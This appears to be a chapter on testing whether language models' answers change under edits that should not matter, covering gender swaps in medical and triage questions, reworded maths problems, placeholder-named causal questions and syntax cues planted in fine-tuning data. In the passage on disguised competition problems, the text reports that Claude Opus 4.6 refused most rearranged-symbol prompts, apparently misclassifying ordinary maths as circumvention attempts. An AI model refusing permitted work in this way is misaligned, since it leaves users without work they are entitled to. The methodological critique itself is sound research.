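Lyu and colleagues also gave language models prompts that described one causal direction or the other. A prompt that matched the review's direction clearly helped LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. GPT-4 scored higher with the rating-first prompt on both kinds of review, so matching made no consistent difference for it. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) recommends the more direct solution of recording the causal direction when collecting the data.

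## Patient details in medical questions and the need for a baseline

Medical exam questions seem a good place to test counterfactual invariance, because many describe a patient whose gender has no bearing on the diagnosis. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, took 919 such questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and swapped the patient's gender by exchanging words like "he" and "she". An 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them.

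Swapping the patient's gender changed the model's answers to about 137 questions, but this doesn't show that the model relies on gender. Paraphrasing one sentence in each question, with the gender left alone, changed the same model's answers to 14.1% of them. The difference is about 7 questions, which could easily be chance. A model that changes one answer in seven after any small change of wording will also do so after a gender swap, even if gender plays no part in its answers.

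The comparison can also provide evidence of a gender effect. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a small but statistically significant difference. The paper's abstract reports only the smaller model's result.

### Why an edit is a compound treatment

Researchers who study medical treatments have long had a similar problem. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, give the example of an operation that several surgeons perform. If the surgeons differ in skill, a patient might survive with one and die with another, so "the effect of surgery" on that patient is not a single quantity. An analyst who wants to define a single effect has to assume *treatment variation irrelevance*, which means that the version of the treatment doesn't affect the outcome. In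 symbols, *Y*(*a*, *k*) = *Y*(*a*, *k*′), where *Y* is the outcome, *a* is the treatment, and *k* and *k*′ are any two versions of it.

In a medical question, the treatment is the patient's gender and the versions are the ways of writing it, such as "a 28-year-old woman", "28F" or just "she". Any edit that changes the gender also changes particular words, and a language model may react to those words for reasons unrelated to gender. Yang and colleagues therefore call such an edit a *compound treatment*. Veitch and colleagues define counterfactual invariance using "the" text as it would have been had the factor been different, which obscures this difficulty because many texts fit that description.

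An analyst could study one exact version of a treatment, such as surgery by a named surgeon, or show that all versions have the same effect. VanderWeele and Hernan also consider averaging over the versions, and this average is often what matters to a patient who cannot choose the surgeon. Similarly, Yang and colleagues measure the average effect of the gender edits as written and ask whether it exceeds the effect of harmless rewording.

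### The test, step by step

1. Count the tokens that the edit changes, as a share of the original text. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. In one 58-token message from a woman whose arms ache when she sneezes, the gender swap changes a single token, or 1.7%.
2. Have another language model, GPT-5.2, paraphrase the original while changing the same share of tokens, to within half a percentage point. In this message it replaced "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense". If 50 attempts all miss the target, keep the closest one that doesn't exceed it.
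3. Give the tested model the original, the edited version and the paraphrase, and record the probability it assigns to each answer.
4. For each question, measure how far the edit moved these probabilities and how far the paraphrase moved them.
5. Subtract the paraphrase's figure from the edit's, and use a paired *t*-test to check whether the average difference is above zero.

The main measure in step 4 is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD). Let *P* be the answer probabilities before a change, *Q* the probabilities after it, and *M* the average of the two. Then

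JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The result is 0 if nothing moved and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the original question. The gender swap lowers this to 0.85, and the paraphrase lowers it to 0.93.

| Version | Probability of "yes" | Answer | JSD from the original |
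|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | Yes | |
| Gender swapped | 0.85 | Yes | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased | 0.93 | Yes | 0.001 |

For the gender swap, *M* is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no". The two sums are 0.024 and 0.018, and their average is 0.021, so this question contributes a difference of about 0.02 to the test. The flip rate does not detect this shift because the answer is "yes" in all three rows. It can also exaggerate small shifts. For example, a move from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a full flip, although its divergence is only 0.0003.

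Yang and colleagues checked how much this matters by adding artificial shifts of known size to real model outputs. JSD detected moderate shifts reliably, but the flip rate's detection rate was seldom higher than its false-alarm rate. They also showed why the paraphrase has to match the edit in size. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the flip rate on one question about patients rose from 6% to 14%.

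The test also detected an effect where one was expected. The researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", which makes the swap a causal edit. Llama 3.1 8B changed 87% of its answers, far more than after a paraphrase. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not affect the answer, had almost no more effect than paraphrasing.

### Triage advice

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The MedPerturb Dataset* that language models are more sensitive than clinicians to a patient's gender and writing style. They gave patient descriptions to four models and 36 medical students, who judged whether each patient could manage at home, should come in, and needed a test or referral. Some versions swapped or removed the patient's gender. Others made the patient sound uncertain ("maybe", "sort of") or more colourful ("wow", "really"). The study did not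 compare these with versions that were only paraphrased.

It also relied on *mutual information*, which measures how well the answers before an edit predict the answers after it. The researchers took a high value as a sign of stability, but the value also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends a test for 99 patients in 100, and repeats every answer after the edit, scores 0.08 bits. Someone who recommends a test for half the patients, and changes one answer in five after the edit, scores 0.28 bits. The models in the study almost always recommended tests and almost never recommended self-management, so their low scores on those questions are poor evidence that they were less stable than the students.

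Yang and colleagues re-ran the gender and style edits on 100 of the patient descriptions with two Llama 3.1 models. They compared four edits on three questions with each model, and used five measures for each of these 24 comparisons, giving 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved the colourful style and the smaller model, and they came from two of the 24 comparisons. On the question about managing at home, colourful language changed 17 more answers per 100 than the paraphrase did. No gender edit had a significant effect, even against a milder baseline that only added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment."

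These models also give different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In 14 of the 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers more than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 were not significant when compared with the paraphrase. Differences between the two statistical tests may explain part of this gap, but a researcher who controlled only for random variation would have reported many more effects.

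The style results are less certain than the gender results because the paraphrases are worse. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched the target size. The style edits typically rewrote more than half of the text, and it is hard to paraphrase that much without changing the meaning. In the message about sneezing, the paraphrase matched to the colourful version added that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asked whether to "consider this urgent", and a doctor might reasonably respond to either addition. Such additions make the baseline too high, which can hide a real effect of style. Imperfect rewrites cause a similar problem in tests of reward models.

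A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses physicians as the baseline instead of paraphrases. Ten physicians and five models answered the same three questions about original and edited cases. On the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the edit, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases where their majority recommendation didn't change nearly guarantees that they will look stable.

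This is good evidence that models change their advice when doctors don't. In one case, a patient with stomach trouble described lunch in slightly more tentative words, and all five models switched to recommending a test or referral. But without a paraphrase condition, the study can't show that gender or tone caused the changes rather than the rewording itself. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, was less accurate about visits for women than for men, but the gap remained when the researchers changed the patients in those same cases to men, so something about the cases other than gender probably explains it.

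### Pain medication

In *Q-Pain*, Logé, Ross and colleagues (2021) wrote descriptions of patients in pain, with blanks for race and gender, and asked language models whether the doctor should prescribe medication. GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, was more likely to refuse medication to Asian men than to several other groups. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment and found significant differences in 5 of 28 comparisons between groups, compared with 7 in the original. For 4 of those 5, paraphrasing the text by a matching amount also significantly changed the probability of refusal.

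They conclude that much of the apparent racial bias may be general sensitivity to wording. The evidence for this is weaker than that from the MedPerturb tests, because two effects can both be statistically significant and still differ greatly in size. The largest of the five differences, 2.9 percentage points between Hispanic and Asian men, is also the only one whose paraphrase effect was not significant after correction.

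A further analysis did test the race effect against a baseline, comparing Black with white men and Asian with white men in GPT-2 Large and two Qwen3 models. Only one of 12 results was significant, and it disappeared when the baseline was a matched paraphrase instead of an added sentence. But neither pair was among the five with significant differences, so the strongest signs of bias were not tested against a baseline. Yang and colleagues note that Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, found no significant overall bias in eight newer models on the same descriptions.

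### Professors and nurses

The last analysis of *Q-Pain* used regression because JSD does not measure the direction of a change. A fall from 0.95 to 0.85 and a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 have the same divergence, but it matters whether a model consistently favours one group. Yang and colleagues applied the same regression to 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, split equally by gender. They asked Qwen3 models for each person's profession, swapped the gender, and estimated how far the swap moved the answer towards "nurse" or "professor".

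Here they found a clear gender effect. Changing the person in the biography from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49 in the 32-billion-parameter model, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. If the model had been undecided, the probability of "professor" would have fallen from 50% to 38%. But most biographies make the profession obvious, so the model was rarely undecided, and the swap changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. A researcher who looked only at flip rates might have dismissed the effect.

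The excess divergence was also tiny, at 0.005, and detecting it took thousands of biographies. In the MedPerturb re-analysis, the gender swap had an excess of 0.006 in the larger Llama model on the question about tests and referrals, which was not significant with 100 patient descriptions. The null results on gender in triage are therefore stronger evidence against a large effect than against one as small as that found in the biographies.

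Ignoring direction can also hide bias. Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people described by race, gender and age. In the larger Llama model, changing the person described from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.0 on average. None of the 14 demographic changes differed significantly from a paraphrase, but these tests measured only how much the answers changed, not in which direction. A paraphrase that raises half the log-odds by one unit and lowers the other half by one can produce as much divergence as a change of race that raises them all by one. Only the change of race would consistently favour a group, so these results don't settle whether the model discriminates.

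### What a paraphrase baseline can establish

Yang and colleagues say the paraphrase is only one possible baseline, and the choice strongly affects their results. Many style effects in MedPerturb were significant against the added sentence but not against the matched paraphrase. The added sentence changes far fewer tokens, so it is too easy to beat, while a paraphrase that alters the meaning is too hard. Their main claim, that an edit needs *some* baseline, is much easier to defend than any particular choice of baseline. Reworded mathematics problems raise the same statistical issue.

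A more serious limitation is that the baseline itself measures a failure. A paraphrase that keeps the meaning is an environmental edit, and the small DeepSeek model changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions after one. The model therefore fails both tests of counterfactual invariance, the gender edit and the paraphrase. The comparison shows only that the model is no more sensitive to gender than to other wording changes of similar length, so a patient's diagnosis could still depend on either.

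A less stable model also passes this test more easily. The 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model changed half as many answers after a gender swap as the 8-billion-parameter model, but only the larger model showed a significant gender effect, because its answers were more stable under paraphrase. On this evidence, the larger model is the better choice of the two for medical use. Readers need the raw flip rates as well as the difference from the baseline to see this.

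## Mathematics and causal reasoning problems with the surface changed

Mathematical word problems are easier to edit than patients' messages, which are hard to rewrite without changing what a doctor should advise. Researchers can change a problem's story, names or numbers and then compute the new answer.

### The causal graph of a word problem

Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, split a word problem into parts and drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In one of their problems, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. The numbers, *N*, are 12 and 13. The rest of the text, *T*, conveys the operation, *O* (addition), and contains surface wording, *S*, such as Mark's name and the trees. The operation and the numbers determine the correct result, *G* (25). The model's answer is *R*.

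If a model solves the problem properly, the operation and the numbers affect *R* only through *G*, and the surface wording doesn't affect it at all. But there may also be a direct arrow from *S* to *R*, or from *N* to *R*, for instance because some numbers were especially common in the training text. Stolfo and colleagues estimated the strength of these arrows by editing problems. The *total effect* of the numbers is the average change in the model's answer when new numbers replace the old ones. The *direct effect* is the average change when the new numbers give the same result as the old ones:

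total effect = E[δ(*P*, *P*′)], over all new numbers

direct effect = E[δ(*P*, *P*′)], over new numbers with the same *G*

Here *P* and *P*′ are the model's answer probabilities before and after the edit, and δ measures the difference between them. If δ is 1 when the most probable answer changes and 0 otherwise, both effects are flip rates. Both effects are also defined for the text.

| Edit | Before | After | Should the answer change? |
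|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers, new result | 87 candies shared among 29 friends (3) | 35 candies shared among 5 friends (7) | Yes |
| New numbers, same result | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each (130) | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each (130) | No |
| New story, same operation | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts (102) | 6 tickets each for 17 friends (102) | No |
| New story, new operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles (17 for Charles) | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 (29) | Yes |

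The second row fits neither kind of edit defined earlier. It changes causal features in ways that cancel out, so the correct answer stays the same and the prediction should too. Changing the operation always also changes some of the wording, so Stolfo and colleagues could estimate the operation's influence only by comparing the last two rows.

One study tested thirteen models, from GPT-2 to GPT-3, on 437 problem templates with two numbers each. The models had to give the result without any working. Most changed their answers almost as often when new numbers left the correct result the same as when they changed it. For GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, the two rates differed by only about 5 percentage points. The largest GPT-3 models did much better. Davinci-003 changed its answer in 17% of cases when new numbers gave the same result, but this rose to 87% in problems with three numbers.

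The two problems in each pair have the same correct answer, so the model got at least one wrong in at least 87% of those pairs. It may have relied on particular numbers or simply been bad at mental arithmetic, and the direct arrow from *N* to *R* covers both possibilities.

The results also depend on the measure. Stolfo and colleagues' second measure was the relative change in the probability of the correct result. By this measure, the total effect of the numbers on GPT-NeoX was about 1,000 times the direct effect. But a relative change can be huge when the probabilities are tiny. If the probability of a result rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, it is 100 times as likely, but the model will still almost never give it.

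Model size explained part of the improvement, since the gap between total and direct effects grew with the number of parameters in the LLaMA family. Training a small LLaMA model to follow instructions widened its gap only from 9.0 to 9.5 points, so instruction training in general probably doesn't account for GPT-3's results.

### Fifty versions of each question

Later models write out their working, and many do very well on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The questions are public, so a model may have seen them in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They gave these 50 sets of 100 questions to 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. In a separate test, they added an irrelevant clause to each question.

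| Model, all from 2024 | Original 100 questions | New versions | New versions with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

The paper says that every model did worse on the new versions, but its own results show slight gains for o1-mini and the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The results also list the same score on the new versions for five base models and their respective instruction-tuned counterparts, so the 25 models have only 20 distinct scores.

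Mirzadeh and colleagues separately tested the effect of changing only the names, which is an environmental edit. Average accuracy stayed close to the original score, though it still varied from set to set. Accuracy fell further and varied more when they changed the numbers. The names-only versions serve roughly the same purpose as the paraphrases of the medical questions, and they suggest that most of the drop comes from the numbers. A model would show this pattern if it had memorised the original questions, because the memorised answers are wrong once the numbers change, or if it was bad at arithmetic and the new numbers were harder.

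Mirzadeh and colleagues also lengthened the problems. One problem is to calculate the price of a phone call that becomes cheaper after 10 minutes, and the longer versions add another price cut and a discount. With two added clauses, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 79% to 42%, while o1-preview's stayed at about 94%. They interpret these drops as evidence against genuine reasoning, but the longer problems are also harder, and a careful student would make more mistakes on them too.

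### Why 5,000 answers are not 5,000 observations

Phi-3.5-mini's drop from 88% to 82% is less certain than it would be if the 5,000 new questions were unrelated, because they are 50 versions each of 100 questions. A model that can't work out a percentage discount will probably fail most versions of any question that needs one, so each further version adds little information about the model's general ability.

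If the correlation between answers to versions of the same question is 0.5, a standard formula shows that the 5,000 answers carry about as much information as answers to 5,000/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or roughly 196, unrelated questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.9 percentage points. Treating all the answers as independent would give 0.6.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test has a related problem. It compares the 50 set scores with the original score and treats the original score as exact, although that score also comes from just one set of 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's average across the 50 sets was 5.9 points below its original score. Its set scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the original score was only 1.7 standard deviations above the average. The test instead uses the standard error of the average, about 0.5 points, which makes the drop seem to be 12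 standard errors.

*Towards More Rigorous Evaluations*, an earlier re-analysis by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, raised a similar objection and called for a test that treats both scores as uncertain. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open-weight models again (models whose parameters anyone can download). They fitted this equation to each model's answers:

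log-odds of a correct answer = *a* + *b* × *V* + *u*

*V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. *u* has a separate value for each of the 100 templates, so a question that is hard in all its versions does not count as 50 separate failures. The coefficient *b* shows whether new versions are harder than the originals after accounting for differences in difficulty between templates. To measure the uncertainty in *b*, they resampled whole templates, with all their versions, 2,000 times.

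Only 8 of the 20 models changed significantly, by a lenient standard that doesn't correct for running 20 tests. If no model had changed, about one test would still be significant by chance. But a non-significant result doesn't show that there was no drop. With only 100 original questions, the analysis could easily miss a drop of a few points.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger whole numbers than the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, and shown that two of their models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. To check whether the size of the numbers mattered, Długosz and colleagues summed the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in each question. A question containing 44 and 58 scores about 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 scores about 5.4. When they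 added this score to the equation, the difference between originals and new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

They also tried four other prompt formats on the eight models. Two used solutions reworded in ordinary language, one of them with separate headings for the given quantities and the goal. The other two asked for a short Python program, which a computer ran so the model did not have to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the difference was not significant under any of these formats.

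| Model | When the difference remained significant | Explanation suggested by Długosz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | Both ordinary-language formats, neither program format | Weak arithmetic |
| Gemma 2B | Reworded solutions without headings | Difficulty keeping track of quantities |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B | Only the original prompt | Patterns learned from training data |
| Llama 3 8B | Only the original prompt | Trouble solving a problem while following an unfamiliar format |

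The last row is weak evidence that the difference went away. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply with the ordinary-language formats, and the model often returned no answer. A model that fails on both the originals and the new versions will show little difference between them.

The results for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral partly support the original paper. If a model has memorised a question along with a solution in a familiar format, a new format could make that solution harder to reproduce, and the model would lose its advantage on the original questions. Długosz and colleagues see no other explanation for these two models, though they concede that extreme sensitivity to format is hard to rule out. They mainly object to the general conclusion that language models cannot reason, because the drop is uncertain for most of the models and seems to have several causes in the rest.

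They did not study the irrelevant-clause test, OpenAI's models or any more recent models, and the 20 models they studied all have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Their statistical criticism therefore does not cover the largest drops in the original paper.

### Five small kiwis

In one problem with an irrelevant clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, because the size of the kiwis doesn't affect the count. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

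In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the added clause says that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview reduced every price by 10% and answered $261.90. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn such statements into operations because similar statements in their training data required an operation. If so, the phrasing of the clause is an environmental cue for subtraction or multiplication.

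Adding worked examples didn't reliably help. In one experiment, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same question without the irrelevant clause, so a model could have copied the steps and substituted the new numbers. Some models did no better than before, while others improved considerably, including some that were worse at the ordinary questions.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the test was unfair because many such clauses could reasonably affect the answer. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post's test uses new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a clause for each question, which gave 945 usable items, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the clauses to be truly irrelevant. In one rejected clause, reviewers had reclassified three of a player's three-point baskets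 as two-pointers, which could change the player's total.

With all 945 clauses, the drop in accuracy was close to that in the original paper. With the 117 accepted clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sample of 117 is too small to rule out a real drop of a few points, but it is large enough to rule out a drop of 30 points, which is about what GPT-4o lost in 2024.

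Most of the new clauses apparently weren't true environmental edits, but a language model, GPT-5.5, chose which ones to keep. If the same clauses mislead GPT-5.5 and the models under test, it will remove some fair questions that those models would have got wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, as an alternative judge, accepted 36% of the clauses to GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two often disagreed. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero with Opus's larger selection, which makes the result more convincing, but human judges would have been better.

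The post goes too far when it attributes the whole original drop to reasonable caution. It is a mistake to subtract small kiwis from a count of kiwis, or to apply last year's prices to a purchase made today. We can't tell how many of the original questions were as clear as these two without seeing them. The 2026 results do show that recent models can ignore a clearly irrelevant clause, at least in primary-school arithmetic.

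### Competition problems in disguise

Primary-school questions are now too easy to reveal much about the best models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. It keeps the mathematics and numbers the same and changes only the presentation, in 13 ways that a program can exactly reverse.

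Some changes affect the wording. One inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives, and another replaces words with their opposites and lists what each one now means. Others reverse the order of the words, mix two problems letter by letter, or write the text up and down the columns of a grid. The prompt explains how to recover the original text in every case except "not not", which needs no explanation.

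| Model | Average drop in accuracy over the 13 changes |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's result, unlike the others, came from refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to get around its restrictions. The refusals don't show how Claude would have solved the problems.

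For the open models, the scores for each type of change are more informative than the average. All the models did fairly well when only the wording changed, which is the closest of these changes to an ordinary environmental edit. The open models did badly when they had to reassemble text from letters or grids. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3 scored 16% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and about 1% when it ran up and down the columns. Gemini scored 99% and 65% on the same two layouts.

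The grids don't establish Golikov and colleagues' conclusion that the open models' reasoning is too closely fitted to standard text, because a model has to decode each problem before solving it, and a single misread number can ruin the solution. Rearranging individual letters is also unusually hard for language models, because one token often covers several letters. Answers that ran past 32,000 tokens counted as wrong, so slow decoding could lower a model's score even if it could do the mathematics. A test that only required models to recover the original text would have helped to separate decoding failures from reasoning failures.

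### Causal questions with the names removed

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" in causal questions with placeholders such as X₁ and X₂, and compared the accuracy of fourteen models before and after. Its main dataset, CLadder, supplies the probabilities needed to answer each question. A question might give the rates of an illness among people who do and don't receive a treatment, and ask whether the treatment makes the illness more likely. The names are an environmental feature because the answer should follow from the probabilities whatever the variables are called.

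They also used CRASS, a set of 274 multiple-choice questions about what would have happened if a situation had been different, and 1,000 questions from e-CARE, which tests everyday knowledge of causes and effects. The table gives the average for the nine largest models, each with at least 70 billion parameters, and the drop for DeepSeek-R1, which Yu and Zhou tested separately. The CLadder figures cover only questions about the effect of an intervention.

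| Dataset | Original wording | With placeholders | Drop in points | DeepSeek-R1's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder | 64.2% | 57.5% | 6.7 | 3.2 |
| CRASS | 91.6% | 62.0% | 29.6 | 15.7 |
| e-CARE | 81.1% | 63.0% | 18.1 | 15.1 |

The five smaller models lost 7.6 points on CLadder, so model size made almost no difference there. Their accuracy fell most on topics about which people have strong prior beliefs, by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking. It rose by 9 points on questions about water. Yu and Zhou conclude that the models answer from memorised associations between familiar words.

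The drops on CRASS and e-CARE are poor evidence for this, because in those datasets the placeholders replaced every noun. "The vase fell on the tiles" would become "The X₁ fell on the X₂", and a reader could not tell whether anything broke. In questions that depend on everyday knowledge, the nouns are often causal features, and removing them can leave too little information to answer. Yu and Zhou did not test people on the edited questions, so their results don't show how much accuracy a good reasoner would lose.

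CLadder is a fairer test, but some of the edits to its problems also introduced errors. In one of the paper's examples, the premises give the probability of freckles, and the question asks whether taking the assigned drugs makes freckles more likely. After the edit, the premises call freckles X₃, but the question asks about X₂, which had replaced "treatment". In another, the premises still mention people who "drink coffee", while the question asks about "X₂ coffee". Yu and Zhou describe such results as mildly ungrammatical, but in both cases the edited question no longer matches the information needed to answer it.

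They argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause, because the placeholders made no difference on questions that already used made-up words. But the smaller models were near chance on those questions before the edit, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The same is true of questions about simple observed associations, where average accuracy was 51% both before and after the edit. The variation between topics is better evidence that familiar words matter, though a few badly edited templates could produce some of it. Repeating the test with corrected placeholders would be fairly easy.

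### Does written-out reasoning help?

The fourteen main models in *Caliper*, like those in Stolfo and colleagues' study, had to answer without showing their working. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how well language models solve difficult problems in current use. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had a smaller drop than the average large model on all three datasets. It failed to give a usable answer about 20% of the time, but the direction of the result was the same whether or not those cases counted as errors.

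The 2024 results on irrelevant clauses show the same pattern. Adding the clauses lowered the score of o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, by 15 points and that of GPT-4o by 32. Both models wrote out their steps, so that alone can't explain the difference. The cause may be o1-preview's training in longer reasoning or other differences between the models.

Asking a small model to show its working is much less effective. Yu and Zhou gave their five smaller models a template for listing the causal graph and working through the answer. The average drop in accuracy between the original and edited CLadder questions shrank from 7.0 to 3.8 points, but accuracy fell on both sets, from 63% to 57% on the original questions and from 56% to 53% on the edited ones. With another step-by-step prompt, 48% of the responses contained no usable answer. The models could write only 256 tokens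 under that prompt, so many responses may have been cut off.

According to the best evidence from 2026, frontier reasoning models depend little on surface form in mathematics. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the disguised competition problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 ignored clearly irrelevant clauses. Developers have since released stronger models. Written reasoning alone does not make a model robust to such changes, because the open models that lost about half their accuracy on the disguised problems also reason at length. None of these studies compared the same frontier model with reasoning on and off, which would measure the effect of reasoning most directly.

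A model's own long reasoning can also distract it. Golikov and colleagues asked models to solve several ordinary competition problems in a single response and scored only the last one. Accuracy on that problem fell for all five open models, which had 7 to 120 billion parameters. In the models whose internals they could examine, the middle and later layers still gave about 10% to 16% of their attention to the earlier, unrelated problems while working on the last one.

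## Correlations planted in fine-tuning data

Outsiders could not easily tell why models failed on reworded mathematics problems, because they did not know which problems were in the training data. Researchers who plant a cue in the training data know which cue was available and how strong it was. But most of these experiments start from a pretrained model, so the researchers control only what fine-tuning adds.

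### A sentence structure for each kind of fact

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tied the grammar of a sentence to its subject area. They took pairs such as Paris and France from a database of Wikipedia facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. One sentence for countries was "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". Sentences about artistic genres had a different structure but were equally vague. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, a family of open models, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples.

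In the tests, the model had to supply the second member of the pair. The sentence had either the usual structure for that kind of fact or the structure used for another kind, and the researchers also varied the words. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned versions at 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, in that order.

| Wording | Usual structure | Borrowed structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93%, 92%, 94% | 42%, 51%, 40% |
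| Synonyms | 91%, 91%, 93% | 40%, 43%, 42% |
| Antonyms | 90%, 90%, 93% | 41%, 49%, 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 24%, 22%, 13% | 25%, 27%, 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 53%, 75%, 84% | 44%, 63%, 50% |

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious correlation between syntax and subject area, and that syntax can override meaning. The antonym row is weaker support for this than it seems. The models still gave the old answer about nine times in ten after words were replaced with their opposites, but a causal edit needs a new correct answer, and these sentences don't have one. Nobody can sensibly complete "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to". Another antonym version describes Paris as lacking "a superficial detachment" with something, which is close to a double negative, so "France" is still a reasonable answer.

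The results on random words are stronger evidence, and they count against the conclusion. The random words kept the sequence of parts of speech, so a model that relied on structure alone should have done well, but accuracy was between 13% and 24%. Under the paper's scheme for diagnosing such failures, a model that relies on structure scores well on both antonyms and random words, and one that relies on particular words scores badly on both. The fine-tuned models fit neither pattern. They apparently needed both the structure and words that made some sense in it.

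The paraphrase is the cleanest environmental edit in the table, since it changes a sentence's structure and keeps its meaning. It lowered accuracy by 40 points in the smallest model, 17 in the middle one and 10 in the largest. The models therefore depended on the sentence forms they were trained on, but the larger ones did so less. Shaib and colleagues' claim that model size did not reduce the reliance on syntax holds only for the borrowed structures.

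### Could memorised facts explain it?

Borrowed structures roughly halved accuracy, so memorised pairs such as Paris and France can't fully explain the results. A model relying only on those pairs would answer "France" whatever the structure. Memorised sentences can't fully explain the results either, because synonyms made almost no difference. Memorisation may still account for much of the 40% to 51% accuracy that remained with borrowed structures, since OLMo 2 had been trained on about three trillion tokens before the experiment and must already have learned many of these facts.

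A more serious problem is that the sentences never state which fact they are about. Shaib and colleagues made every template a neutral claim of association, so that a phrase like "is located in" would not reveal the subject area. This left the sentence's structure as the main clue to what the model should answer. Asked about Catalonia, a model answered "Spain" in the structure for countries and "province" in the structure for categories. For the United Kingdom, switching to a different structure changed the answer from "London" to "England". These answers count as errors, but a person who had learned from thousands of examples which structure went with which kind of answer might well have answered the same way.

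In this dataset, the structure was arguably a causal feature, because it determined which answer was correct. The experiment is good evidence that models quickly learn a link between grammar and subject, but not that they prefer grammar to meaning, since the meaning was almost no help. A better test would use sentences that name the relation, such as "The capital of France is", in a structure that had always appeared with another subject.

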